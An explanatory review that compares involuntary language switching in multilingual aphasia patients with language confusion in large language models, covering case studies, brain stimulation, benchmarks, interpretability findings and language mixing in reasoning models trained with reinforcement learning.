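Abutalebi and colleagues (2000), in *Do subcortical structures control 'language selection' in polyglots?*, described a woman who spoke Armenian from birth, started English at school at four, and learned Italian as an adult after settling in Italy. She was still using all three languages regularly when she had a stroke. Martín-Fernández, Gabarrós and Fernandez-Coello (2022), in *Intraoperative Brain Mapping in Multilingual Patients*, place the damage in the white matter next to the left caudate nucleus. The caudate is part of the basal ganglia, clusters of cells deep in the brain that help to select actions. When asked about her daily life, the patient said sentences such as "Oggi I can not say il mio nome to you", where the Italian means "today" and "my name".

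The stroke left her with halting speech, about equally impaired in all three languages. In a naming test she had only mild difficulty finding words but much more difficulty producing them in the language the examiner requested. In the same session she said "orologio" when the examiner wanted the English word "clock", and "clock" when the examiner wanted "orologio", so she knew both words. She was fully aware of the problem, and people who spoke only one language could not understand her. Her orientation, short-term memory and object recognition were normal, but Fyndanis and Lehtonen found no mention of tests of inhibition or task switching.

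She never replaced an English or Italian word with an Armenian one, which complicates the idea that her lesion simply released every rival language. Armenian was her first language but the one she used least. This suggests that whether a language intrudes depends partly on how active it is to begin with, which both the suppression and the competition accounts allow.

### Dr. T

*Executive and Language Control in the Multilingual Brain* describes Dr. T, a retired radiologist in Hong Kong. She had spoken Cantonese from birth, and learned English from age 13 and Mandarin in her early twenties. A head injury at 77 caused a large lesion in her left frontal lobe and a smaller one where the left temporal and parietal lobes meet. She developed Wernicke's aphasia, in which speech is fluent but much of it makes no sense, and she had trouble following even one-step spoken commands. She understood written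 language much better, scoring 75% in Cantonese and English and 85% in Mandarin.

The researchers asked her to name 85 pictures in each language and to talk about related topics with one of the authors, using a different language each day. They then counted the correct words she said in a language they had not requested.

| Language requested | Task | In Cantonese | In English | In Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
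| Cantonese | Naming | – | 3.6% | 6.7% |
| Cantonese | Conversation | – | 1.1% | 31.0% |
| English | Naming | 21.9% | – | 4.6% |
| English | Conversation | 26.9% | – | 5.7% |
| Mandarin | Naming | 30.8% | 1.4% | – |
| Mandarin | Conversation | 30.9% | 0.5% | – |

Her husband, who was her age and spoke the same three languages, hardly ever did this. Most of Dr. T's intrusions were in Cantonese, the dominant language of her life, or went between Cantonese and Mandarin, which are closely related. Conversation clearly increased the intrusions only when she was supposed to speak Cantonese. The researchers suggest that connected speech takes more effort than naming and left her less capacity for control, but this does not explain why her English and Mandarin hardly changed.

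She also did badly on two tests of executive function, the general ability to plan, switch tasks and resist distraction. On a version of the Stroop task she scored 3 out of 25, while her husband scored 25. On the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the rule for sorting cards changes without warning, she kept using old rules more often than 99% of people do. Her score on a test of non-verbal reasoning was normal. The researchers conclude that the frontal lesion damaged one system that controls both languages and other tasks. However, someone with severe aphasia might fail a colour-word test like the Stroop because of the aphasia itself, and someone who struggles to follow spoken commands might misunderstand the sorting task.

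Fyndanis and Lehtonen do not count Dr. T as a clear pathological case because her conversation partner presumably understood all three languages, which is a fair objection to calling her switching involuntary. But if she switched only to find words she had lost, we would expect her to rely on English, in which she scored 46% for speaking, against 35% in each of the others, and she almost never did.

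### Does the kind of error show where the damage is?

Nardone and colleagues repeat an older generalisation that mixing mainly follows damage to the left parietal and temporal lobes, while the regions responsible for switching are less certain. The engineer's case seemed to show that frontal damage causes switching. The two patients with frontal damage but no aphasia fit this pattern, since the engineer never mixed languages and the South Tyrolean man rarely did.

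Switching and mixing are useful descriptions of speech, but the other cases suggest that they do not reliably indicate where the injury is. The Armenian speaker mixed languages after damage deep in the brain, not in the parietal or temporal lobe. Dr. T had both frontal and temporoparietal damage, but she invented so many words that the researchers could not tell where her sentences ended, so they could not distinguish switching from mixing. A ten-year-old boy described by Mariën and colleagues both switched and mixed. He spoke English with his parents and Dutch at school, and after two strokes he combined the languages in his sounds, word forms and grammar, even with people who knew only one of them.

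Involuntary errors are more consistently associated with damage in or near the basal ganglia. Fyndanis and Lehtonen identify three patients whose errors were clearly and mostly involuntary, and all three had such damage. They were the Armenian speaker, the boy, and a Spanish-English man, described by Ansaldo and colleagues, who could not stop switching languages and spoke more slowly when he tried. This is only three patients, and the boy's strokes also affected several other regions.

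Six months after the second stroke, he had stopped involuntarily switching and mixing languages, but he still had trouble naming things. Blood flow had returned to his left frontal lobe and left basal ganglia, but not to the thalamus (a relay station deep in the brain) or the left temporal and parietal areas. We'd expect this pattern if language control and other language abilities depend on different parts of the brain.

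### The proposed control network

Abutalebi and Green proposed in 2008 that a network on the left side of the brain selects the language. Its main parts, as *Executive and Language Control in the Multilingual Brain* and Martín-Fernández and colleagues describe them, are:

- the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, which keeps the current goal in mind, holds back unwanted responses and corrects errors
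- the anterior cingulate, which detects errors, such as a word in the wrong language
- the caudate nucleus, which supervises the choice of language and helps to plan speech
- the inferior parietal lobule, towards the back of the brain, which directs attention towards or away from the language in use, or, in another description, supports working memory

The network links processes like those in Green's model, such as holding a goal and suppressing a rival, to brain regions. Some of the evidence for it comes from brain imaging of healthy people. Festman, Rodriguez-Fornells and Münte (2010), in *Individual differences in control of language interference in late bilinguals*, describe an experiment by Crinion and colleagues in which bilinguals saw pairs of words with related meanings. Activity in the left caudate fell when both words were in the same language but not when the language changed,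 so this region seems to respond to a word's language as well as its meaning.

Parts of this scheme fit the patients badly. The engineer's tumour mainly affected his left anterior cingulate, the supposed error detector, yet he noticed his errors and apologised for them. Perhaps the less damaged right side was enough to detect them. The parietal lobe seems to have a different role from the other regions. According to the report on Dr. T, damage there usually makes it hard to switch out of a language, and nobody had observed involuntary switching after a parietal lesion alone.

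Researchers also disagree about whether the network controls only language. The boy sorted cards normally despite his involuntary switching, whereas Dr. T did very poorly. Fyndanis and Lehtonen describe two patients of Green and colleagues who had opposite problems. One, with damage to the basal ganglia, did badly on a verbal test of control, and the other, with parietal damage, did badly on a non-verbal one. Fyndanis and Lehtonen tentatively conclude that control of language is at least partly separate from control of other actions.

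Festman and colleagues found a link between language control and general cognitive control in healthy people, which favours the view that the two share a mechanism. They divided 29 Russian-German bilinguals into 13 who often used the wrong language when naming pictures and 16 who seldom did. The first group also made more errors on a puzzle that requires planning, a go/no-go task and a test of divided attention. But they also rated their written German lower (2.7 against 3.6 on a four-point scale) and did worse on two verbal intelligence tests, so weaker control may not be the only difference between the groups.

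### Causing and stopping switches with stimulation

If a region helps to select the language, disturbing it should change the language and little else. Surgeons sometimes keep patients awake during brain operations and apply a weak current while they speak, to find out which tissue to spare. The man who switched from French to Chinese while counting was one of these patients. Kho, Duffau and colleagues (2007) reported his case in *Involuntary language switching in two bilingual patients during the Wada test*, along with that of a Dutch speaker who switched to English when doctors used a drug to briefly put the left half of the brain to sleep. Neither had a language disorder. Because the first man changed languages without a pause and could change back, Martín-Fernández and colleagues think it unlikely that the current merely disrupted his French and left him with Chinese, which he spoke only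 moderately well.

Reviews describe three more patients in whom an electric current had this effect. One changed from French to English when surgeons stimulated the back of the left temporal lobe, and again when they stimulated a bundle of fibres connecting it to the frontal lobe. Another, whose first language was German, changed from French to English during stimulation of the left middle frontal gyrus. The third changed from Italian to Serbian, the patient's first language, during stimulation of an area where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. *Repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation may induce language switching in bilingual patients* (Holtzheimer, Fawaz and colleagues, 2005) describes two more patients, who switched languages unexpectedly after magnetic pulses through the skull. That makes four cases with electric current, two with magnetic pulses and one with a drug. The sites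 are too scattered for a single switch in the brain, but a network could account for them.

Sierpowska and colleagues reported on two Spanish-Catalan bilingual patients in 2013. Surgeons had to remove part of one patient's left middle frontal gyrus because of a tumour. The patient began switching involuntarily to Catalan and continued to do so after surgery. In 2018 the same group tested nine Spanish-Catalan patients while they switched languages on cue. Electrical stimulation disrupted switching at ten sites in the middle frontal gyrus and six in the inferior frontal gyrus below it. It disrupted naming mostly at sites in the inferior frontal gyrus. Choosing a language and finding a word therefore seem to depend on partly different tissue.

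Nardone and colleagues temporarily reduced the South Tyrolean patient's switching by applying magnetic pulses over his left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, near the lesion, in a pattern meant to excite the tissue. Over the next 20 minutes, the share of utterances in the correct language rose from 58% to 93% in German and from 56% to 90% in Italian. An hour after the stimulation, it had fallen back to 65% and 62%. A pattern meant to inhibit the tissue lowered the share to 40% in German and 42% in Italian. Pulses over the right prefrontal cortex or the back of the head made no significant difference.

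The patient was recovering during these weeks, but his results before stimulation stayed between 56% and 58% in all six sessions, so recovery does not explain the changes. The pulses also gave him no new information about which language to use. They improved both his German and his Italian, so they can't have worked just by strengthening one of them. They must have helped whichever language he intended to speak, either by supporting it or by holding the other back. This is the result required by the fifth test proposed earlier, that intervening on the selector restores the mode.

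Another limitation of the experiment, besides the single patient, is that the same pulses had no measurable effect on eight healthy bilinguals. The healthy participants had little room to improve, but the inhibitory pattern could have worsened their performance and did not. The researchers suggest that a damaged network is easier to disturb than a healthy one.

### Switching to find a word

Many people with aphasia have anomia, or difficulty finding words. A bilingual who can't find a word in one language may still be able to say it in the other, and a listener who knows both will understand. Switching languages is then a sensible way to work around anomia, rather than a failure to control which language to speak.

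Goral, Norvik and Jensen (2019) defended this explanation with a study of eleven multilingual people who had aphasia after a stroke. The examiners kept to one language, but the participants knew that the examiner or interpreter spoke at least two. Participants mixed languages more when their aphasia was more severe and when they had to speak their weaker language. The researchers concluded that mixing was a way of coping with missing words and recommended dropping the word "pathological". A detailed study of one participant, a Hebrew-English bilingual, also found more mixing in English, his weaker language, in which he had more trouble retrieving words.

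These results fit the control explanation almost as well. A speaker with weak control should find it hardest to keep out the stronger language, and so should also mix more when using the weaker one. People with more severe aphasia often have larger lesions, which are more likely to include regions that control language. The case of a bilingual French-English man in *The Role of the Cognitive Control System in Recovery from Bilingual Aphasia* (2016) is ambiguous in the same way. Within days of his stroke, he went from an almost complete loss of language to severe anomia and increased switching. He might have switched because he couldn't find words, or because he had recovered enough speech for a control problem to show.

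Difficulty finding words is a poor explanation for why some of the other patients switched languages. The engineer and the South Tyrolean man had no aphasia, and both switched whole utterances. The Armenian speaker could produce both "clock" and "orologio" in one session, although people with aphasia can lose a word for a moment and find it again later. An 89-year-old Swiss man described by Leemann and colleagues is harder to classify. He had spoken French all his life and had learned German at school but hardly ever used it. After a stroke he spoke mostly German, even to his wife, who did not know the language, so he is unlikely to have chosen it to make himself understood. But the stroke may have damaged his French more than his German, in which case he may not have noticed that she couldn't understand him.

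The two explanations can also apply to one person at different times. The ten-year-old boy's involuntary switching stopped, but Mariën and colleagues thought he still switched deliberately when he couldn't find a word.

### Letting patients choose the language

Grunden, Piazza and colleagues (2020), in *Voluntary Language Switching in the Context of Bilingual Aphasia*, tested whether patients benefit from being allowed to switch languages. They compared seven people with mild or moderate aphasia with ten healthy people of similar age. All had learned Catalan and Spanish in early childhood and used both regularly. Each person named 30 pictures, first in two blocks that required a single language, then in a longer block where they could use whichever language came most naturally but were asked to switch several times.

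The patients switched on 49.7% of trials in the free block and the healthy group on 48.0%, so aphasia did not make them switch more or less often. It did make them slower, at an average of 1,363 ms per picture against 877 ms. Free choice helped the patients more than the others:

| Accuracy | One language required | Free choice, same language as before | Free choice, switched language |
|---|---|---|---|
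| Patients | 78.9% | 90.6% | 90.1% |
| Healthy group | 94.0% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

The patients' improvement is what we would expect if mixing languages helps people get around missing words, but the design exaggerates the improvement. The free block always came last, after participants had named every picture four times. A correct name in the wrong language also counted as an error in the single-language blocks but not in the free block. The patients made such errors, including ones they went on to correct, on 6.8% of single-language trials, which could account for more than half of their improvement.

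These errors are evidence about language control. The researchers had not chosen the patients for involuntary switching, yet the patients used the wrong language far more often than the healthy group, whose rate was 0.67%. Errors were about equally common in both directions. In 11 cases, a patient said the name in the wrong language and then corrected it. The patient could evidently produce the right word a moment later, so a lasting loss of the word cannot explain these errors, though a brief delay in finding it could.

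The averages also hide large differences between patients. Two had unusually large switch costs. Three, including one of those two, were unusually slow in the free block compared with the single-language blocks, even when they repeated a language. A fourth was much faster in the free block. Aphasia evidently affects language control differently in different people, and a study of seven patients is too small to show which kinds of damage have which effect.

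### How much a single case can prove

One well-documented patient, a man with no aphasia, spoke Friulian to people he knew could not understand it. His case is enough to show that not every involuntary-looking switch is an attempt to find a missing word, and that selection can fail while both languages remain intact. Studies of other patient groups also support a separation between language selection and language knowledge. Grunden and colleagues cite studies in which people with Parkinson's disease, which damages the basal ganglia, had trouble switching languages despite having no language disorder, while people with semantic dementia, who lose the meanings of words, could still switch.

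Single cases are much weaker evidence about which part of the brain does what. Strokes and tumours seldom damage one region neatly, and scans can miss smaller injuries, as the report on Dr. T acknowledges. Case reports also leave out people with similar damage who keep to one language, so they cannot show how often damage to, say, the caudate leads to switching. Doctors are more likely to write up unusual patients. Cargnelutti and colleagues cite the neurolinguist Michel Paradis's view that the most common outcome of bilingual aphasia, a similar impairment of each language, is underrepresented in the literature, probably because it seems less interesting.

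The cases don't help distinguish suppression from competition either, because both accounts can explain why a patient says "clock" for "orologio". Response times in cued switching could be more informative, but few of these reports include them. Fyndanis and Lehtonen recommend adding verbal and non-verbal tests of control, and using examiners who speak only the language under test and remind the patient of this as often as necessary.

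## Models that answer in the wrong language

Language models sometimes write in a language the user did not want. For example, a user asks in Korean what concrete is made of, and the model gives a good answer in English. The Armenian speaker who said "clock" for "orologio" made the same kind of error, finding the right meaning in the wrong language. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) named this language confusion in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*. The wrong language may fill the whole response, some of its lines or only single words.

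Their Language Confusion Benchmark has 7,100 prompts and covers 15 languages. In the monolingual part, the user writes in one language and expects a reply in it. In the cross-lingual part, the user writes in English and asks for a reply in another language. A program then identifies the language of each line. Let *R* be the set of all responses, *E*<sub>L</sub> those with at least one line in the wrong language, and *E*<sub>W</sub> those with at least one wrong word. The two main scores are:

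$$\text{line-level pass rate} = \frac{|R \setminus E_L|}{|R|}$$

$$\text{word-level pass rate} = \frac{|(R \setminus E_L) \setminus E_W|}{|R \setminus E_L|}$$

The word-level rate excludes responses with a whole line in the wrong language, so it can be misleading on its own. A model that answered 99 of 100 Arabic prompts in English and the last one entirely in Arabic would have a word-level rate of 100% and a line-level rate of 1%.

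In 2024, GPT-4o passed 98.9% of the monolingual prompts at line level. Meta's Llama 3 70B passed 46.0% and answered no Korean prompt entirely in Korean. Post-training seems to have caused Llama 3's low rate. On six languages, including Korean, Llama 3 passed 94.7% before post-training and 12.1% after it. Marchisio and colleagues reproduced a milder form of the effect in another model, Command R. Post-training it on English examples alone lowered its line-level rate from 86.2% to 77.8%, while a mixture with 10% non-English examples raised it to 98.3%.

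The inference account explains this well. If nearly all of the Assistant's replies in post-training are in English, an English reply is a good prediction whatever language the user writes in. Changing the context also helped, as expected under that account. Five sample questions and answers, none of them in the language being tested, raised the correct-language rate of Command R's base version from 86.2% to 99.0%.

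### Confusion points

A confusion point is the position of the first token in the unwanted language. Marchisio and colleagues examined 1,500 positions in 15 Chinese answers by Command R and found nine confusion points, all of them switches to English. The program drew each token at random from a "nucleus", the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 75%. The nucleus held 3.56 tokens on average at confusion points and 1.61 elsewhere. In one answer, the program drew the English word "called", which was only the third most likely option but had a 22% chance.

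Some language confusion therefore comes from random sampling. Raising the temperature, a setting that evens out the token probabilities before sampling, from 0 to 1 lowered Command R's word-level pass rate from 97.2% to 86.5%. Sampling explains much less of the confusion in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Confusion Gate* that the wrong-language token was the most likely one at 57% of the model's confusion points. Always taking the most likely token only reduced the share of translations with stray Chinese or Japanese characters from 4.5% to 4.2%. Yet a token in the right language was among the top three candidates more than 99% of the time.

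### Reading the layers in between

To find out where it loses, researchers decode the intermediate layers into words. The logit lens takes the step that normally turns the last layer's activations into token scores and applies it to an earlier layer:

$$z^{(l)} = U h^{(l)}$$

Here *h*<sup>(*l*)</sup> is the list of numbers at layer *l*, and *U* is the matrix the model uses at the end to score the vocabulary. The result is roughly the word the model would produce if it stopped at that layer. A refinement called TunedLens first corrects the numbers at each layer, because earlier layers may encode the same information differently.

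In models trained mostly on English, the middle layers tend to decode into English even when the prompt and the answer are in another language. *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* gives the example of a model completing a Japanese translation of "Today is hot". The English word "hot" appears first, and the Japanese word replaces it near the final layer. In Llama 2 13B, the meaning is already readable in English at layer 22 of 40.

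*LinguaMap* also compared the activations produced by the same prompt in two languages. In the middle layers of Qwen-3-32B, the English and French versions had a cosine similarity of nearly 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. Words of the target language began to overtake English only after layer 55. BLOOM-7.1B, from a more multilingual project, also had similar activations across languages in its middle layers, but English words never had a probability above 0.1 there. So the shared space seems to be general, while its lean towards English depends on the model. Even for Llama, it may be too strong to say that the model "thinks in English", because the lens can only output tokens, and the token nearest to a language-neutral idea may happen to be English.

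### A late turn that fails

Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, studied why Llama3-8B so often produces English when it should use another language. They used TunedLens to list the ten most likely tokens at every layer for prompts in Arabic, Portuguese, Turkish and Chinese. English tokens dominated the early and middle layers whether or not the answer went wrong. In correct answers, tokens of the right language then rose steeply and overtook English in the last few layers. Just before a confusion point, where the output switches to the wrong language, there was no such rise and English stayed ahead.

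This result was expected at the last layer, since the model went on to write English. The method's new finding is that answers in the right and wrong language look alike until the late layers.

Nie and colleagues then intervened in two ways. In the first, they found each confusion point and replaced the wrong token with the one that a version of the same model with multilingual post-training produced for the same prompt. The share of responses with every line in the right language rose from 36.5% to 68.9%, compared with 96.8% for the multilingual version.

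In the second, they looked for the neurons responsible. A neuron here is one of 14,336 units in each layer that add a fixed list of numbers *v*, scaled by how strongly the unit responds, to the activations. They scored each neuron by how much its contribution raised the log probability of the wrong token *w*:

$$\text{importance} = \log p(w \mid h + v) - \log p(w \mid h)$$

The neurons scored as most important were concentrated in the final layers. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the fault arises there, because the scoring formula counts only a neuron's direct effect on the output. An early neuron that causes the fault through later neurons would score low.

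The choice of neurons mattered a great deal. Setting the 100 most frequently important neurons to zero changed nothing, with 36% of lines in the right language before and after. Choosing those with the highest total importance raised the figure to 67%. The best method compared the model with its multilingual version and chose the neurons whose importance had fallen most after multilingual post-training. Zeroing 100 of these raised the average to 78%. The results of both experiments varied widely by language, as these percentages of lines in the right language show:

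| Language | Unchanged | First wrong token replaced | 100 neurons zeroed | Multilingual version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 77.1 | 95.3 | 92.2 | 99.3 |
| Russian | 28.2 | 83.1 | 89.4 | 100.0 |
| Chinese | 23.4 | 64.1 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
| Vietnamese | 14.8 | 66.1 | 66.5 | 97.9 |
| Turkish | 37.5 | 55.5 | 57.3 | 96.9 |
| Korean | 23.6 | 48.6 | 40.3 | 100.0 |

The edit did little harm elsewhere. Average accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 46.4% to 44.9%, though in Vietnamese it fell from 46% to 37%. Neurons chosen using one set of prompts also worked on another set in the same language.

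### Did the edit repair a controller?

Zeroing 100 neurons removed support for the word in the wrong language, and the model could then write Russian or Chinese. Since zeroing neurons can't repair a damaged part, the model's knowledge of these languages had been intact, as it was in the patients who switched languages involuntarily. But magnetic pulses helped the South Tyrolean man speak whichever language he intended, whereas Nie and colleagues chose the neurons separately for each language, and zeroing them weakened one particular competing language, usually English.

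This fits the competition account best, because English had too much support, and reducing it let the model answer in the intended language. The Turkish results also support this account, since the edit improved Turkish answers even though the total probability of Turkish tokens among the top ten fell from 29.5% to 23.5%. The published results for the edited model don't include English, so a useful further test would be to ask it questions in English. The model should answer in English if the edit repaired the controller, but might not if the edit only removed its tendency towards English.

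The evidence is still consistent with the suppression account, however. Most of the neurons that drove confusion became much less important after multilingual post-training. An earlier part of the multilingual model may have learned to switch them off. If so, the researchers did by hand what a working controller would have done.

*Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* comes closer to operating a selector. It gave models an English sentence to translate "into a target language" without naming one. It then overwrote about 400 of the numbers at a single intermediate layer with their average values for a chosen language, such as Japanese, and the model tended to write in that language. In Llama 2 7B, the sets for Chinese and Japanese shared 193 of their 400 positions, when chance would give about 39, so the languages do not have separate switches. Overwriting more positions made the model switch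 languages more reliably but made the translations worse, so language and meaning are not cleanly separate either. The experiment shows that the activations represent the output language and that later layers use this representation, but it does not show what normally sets it.

### How one wrong token affects the rest

In the first of the two experiments on Llama3-8B, the replacement token closed more than half of the gap to the multilingual version, even though it added no information about the user's wishes beyond what was already clear from the prompt. Because a model works from the text so far, an English word produced by mistake makes more English likely.

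*OLA* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) found that when a model began its response to the study's mostly English prompts in the wrong language, it hardly ever switched to the right one later, though people who slip into the wrong language sometimes stop and correct themselves.

However, small intrusions often stay small. The nine confusion points in Command R's Chinese answers occurred in only five answers, so the model must have returned to Chinese more than once. *TLPO* (Choo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. Not counting English words as errors, about 3.3% of the responses contained a word in an unwanted script, but only 0.08% of all words did. Ordinary text may explain why some intrusions spread and others don't. A Korean sentence usually continues in Korean after a foreign name or technical term, whereas a paragraph that opens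 in English usually continues in English. When a model does return to the right language, it generally leaves the stray word uncorrected, unlike a speaker who goes back to repair an error.

If the first wrong-language token causes much of the confusion, training should concentrate on it. Choo and colleagues tested a method that generated a response from the model, found that token, and took the 16 most likely tokens at its position. The method then trained the model to make the wrong-language candidates less likely while preserving the relative probabilities of the acceptable ones. The share of responses free of confusion rose from 96.7% to 99.2%, while average accuracy on other tasks fell only from 58.4% to 58.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning on whole responses reduced confusion just as much but lowered accuracy to 50.7%.

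The training directly adjusted only the 16 candidates, but it also lowered the probability of other wrong-language tokens. Choo and colleagues suggest that tokens of one language depend on shared components, so weakening some tokens weakens the others. This resembles the evidence that bilinguals suppress a whole language, including words they have not recently said.

### Right answers in the wrong language

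*LinguaMap* tested Qwen-3-32B on multiple-choice exam questions in six languages. When the whole prompt was in one language, the model got 51.8% right, and 45.2% of its responses were in the intended language. With English instructions around a question in another language, accuracy rose to 60.5%, but only 8.4% of responses were in the language of the question. A user who writes instructions in English might want an English answer, so it is debatable how many of the other responses were mistakes. This ambiguity doesn't arise when the whole prompt is in one language.

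Further training of only the last two layers raised the share of responses in the right language from 8.4% to 99.6%. The training included worked reasoning in the language of each question, and accuracy also rose, to 74.4%, so the model learned more than which language to use. The middle layers kept their shared representation. When *LinguaMap* trained randomly chosen layers instead, 98.3% of responses were in the right language, but accuracy fell to 1.7%. Many parts of the network can evidently make the model answer in a given language, but the late layers stand out because researchers can change them without ruining the answers.

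A single irrelevant sentence can change the language a model answers in. In *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination*, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) put a Hindi sentence before English trivia questions. They used it to tell the model that the sentence was unrelated to the question and should be ignored. Llama-3.1-8B still used Hindi script in 58% of its answers. Of these answers, 148 were to questions the model had answered correctly without the Hindi sentence, and 120 of the 148 were still correct, such as "Colombia" spelled in Hindi script. An automatic marker that looked for the English spelling would have counted those 120 as wrong.

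On the inference account, Hindi in the prompt is some evidence for a Hindi answer. Four other models were given the same evidence, and none used Hindi script in more than about 1% of answers. One of them was Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller relative with the same token vocabulary. Three of the four instead answered "I don't know" much more often. An explanation therefore has to include both the context and the weight that each model learned in training to give such a cue.

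Oh and colleagues studied prompts that mix languages without saying which one to answer in, so the model has to infer it. In one type, an English question contains a few Korean nouns, such as the words for "warm-up set" and "exercise". Native speakers agreed that the reply should be in English, the language that supplies the grammar. Gemini 3 Pro replied in English 21.7% of the time and GPT-5.1 24.4%. Both almost always answered in the right language when the prompt named it.

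The two models could write English but misjudged what the user wanted, unlike the Italian engineer, who knew the right language but could not keep to it. Across the models in the study, the language of the reply tended to follow the share of Korean letters in the prompt and the language of its last word. Telling models to choose a language before answering did not reliably help, although more than 92% of the answers were in the language the model had chosen.

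Adding the rule to the system prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's score to 96.5%, much as the inference account predicts. But it raised GPT-5.1's only to 41.5% and lowered Qwen 2.5's from 75.2% to 26.0%, so clearer instructions do not reliably fix the problem.

Other errors in the same study are harder to attribute to the context. About 5% of the responses that were correctly in Korean included a sentence in a third language, such as Japanese or Russian, although the prompts contained only Korean and English. A few answers changed script in the middle of a word. These errors were more common after post-training, which the researchers interpret as a loss of stability.

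### Adding a selector

Zhang and colleagues built the kind of device assumed in the suppression account and attached it to existing models without changing them. Their Language Confusion Gate is a small network that reads the model's last activations before each token and predicts which families of tokens are acceptable next: Chinese and Japanese, Latin script, symbols, or everything else. If a token from an unacceptable family could otherwise be sampled, the gate excludes it.

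The gate learns from the model's own predictions after a correction. The score of token *i* is the product of the activations *h* and the token's own list of numbers *e*<sub>*i*</sub>, which can be broken down as:

$$z_i = \lVert h \rVert \, \lVert e_i \rVert \cos\theta_i$$

The cosine measures how well the token fits the activations, and ‖*e*<sub>*i*</sub>‖ is the length of the token's vector, which does not depend on the context. In Qwen3-8B, 10.7% of the Chinese and Japanese tokens have vectors among the longest 5% in the vocabulary, compared with 0.14% of the tokens for less common scripts. A Chinese token can therefore score higher than a better-fitting Hebrew one because its vector is longer. Dividing each score by the vector's length removed the wrong-language tokens from the top ten in one example.

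This is some of the clearest evidence that a model can fail without making a mistaken inference. In such cases the activations fit the intended language better, but the model outputs the other language because it has a fixed advantage at the last step. Biased competition between the languages can explain these errors without a broken suppressor. This explanation covers only some errors, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, because English and Chinese tokens are both long and still replace one another.

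With the gate, the share of Qwen3-8B's translations that contained unwanted Latin letters fell from 12.1% to 2.0%, and stray Chinese and Japanese characters fell from 4.5% to 0.1%. Translation quality stayed the same. To keep the text coherent, the gate always allows the script of the previous word, so it has to block an unwanted script at the first token. If it misses that token, the error can continue.

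The gate allowed 86.7% of the English insertions that human judges had found natural. A cruder filter would ban every foreign word, including names such as "Python" and the language switches that sometimes help a model reason. The gate did make English insertions rarer, however. On sentences whose reference translations contained Latin letters, 46.3% of Qwen3-8B's translations used such letters without the gate and 25.9% with it, compared with 38.4% of the references. The gate also cannot distinguish Spanish from English, because both use the Latin script.

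### How common the fault is now

Estimates depend heavily on what counts as an error. Choo and colleagues found language confusion in 3.3% of responses when they allowed English words, but in 36.7% when they counted any English as an error. Many of the additional cases were probably harmless, since abbreviations and technical terms are often in English. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) still uses the 2024 benchmark and its line-level pass rate. Zhang and colleagues avoided that benchmark because some of its prompts call for mixed languages and its detector makes mistakes.

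They instead had models translate sentences into languages such as Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai, using only sentences whose reference translations contained no Latin letters. The percentages of translations with characters from an unwanted script were:

| Model | Chinese or Japanese | Latin |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.57 | 0.67 |
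| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 0.67 | 1.06 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.27 | 5.07 |

These models date from 2025, and their developers may already have applied a filter like the gate. When the intended language is clear, leading commercial models now seldom answer in another, and the problem mostly affects smaller or open models. But GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro still chose the wrong language for most English questions that included a few Korean words and didn't specify a language for the answer.

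## Models that mix languages while reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, often running to thousands of words, before they answer. These steps can mix languages even when the answer does not. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an English question about how many of the first hundred positive integers are divisible by 3, 4 and 5. The model starts in English, reduces the problem to finding multiples of 60, and looks for them in Chinese. It then returns to English to conclude that there is only one, and answers in English.

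An answer in a language the user can't read is an error. Reasoning that mixes languages is harder to judge, because the user mainly wants a correct answer and the mixing may help the model find one.

### Why the reward leaves the language free

The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Its precursor, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. In this training, the model attempts many problems, and a program adjusts its parameters to make high-reward attempts more likely. According to the company's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1-Zero earned reward for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning and answer between the required markers. The reward did not depend on the language of the reasoning, and R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

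A formula from Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, makes the gap in the reward clear. Let *x* be the problem, *z* the written reasoning and *y* the correct answer. With reward only for correctness, the model's expected reward on the problem is its probability of producing *y*, summed over every possible *z*:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, z)$$

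The reasoning affects the reward only through the last factor, the probability that it leads to the correct answer. An English version and a half-Chinese version get the same reward if they lead to the correct answer equally often. Sullivan and Koller prove that a model can drift arbitrarily far from ordinary human language under such a reward, whereas training on a fixed set of examples limits the drift. Their proof does not show that the reward causes drift. They also doubt that language mixing counts as drift, because bilingual people mix languages too.

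The training method could also spread switches that contribute nothing. For each problem, R1-Zero made 16 attempts, and the method compared each attempt's reward *r*<sub>*i*</sub> with the average for the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If half of the attempts receive a reward of 1 and half receive 0, the correct ones score about +1 and the others about −1. Training then makes the whole text of a correct attempt more likely, including any Chinese words it happens to contain.

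### The language-consistency reward

For DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language:

$$\text{Reward}_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{number of words}}$$

This discourages mixing without forbidding it. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, writing 5% of the reasoning in another language lowers the total by 0.05. That much mixing would still increase the total reward on average if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 5 percentage points.

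*DeepSeek-R1* offers only thin evidence that mixing languages helps a model reason. Later studies often cite its remark that the language reward slightly reduced performance, but the experiment behind that remark used a much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters. Without the reward, the smaller model's reasoning became steadily less consistent in language during training. The reward kept consistency stable, left mathematics results about the same and made coding results slightly worse.

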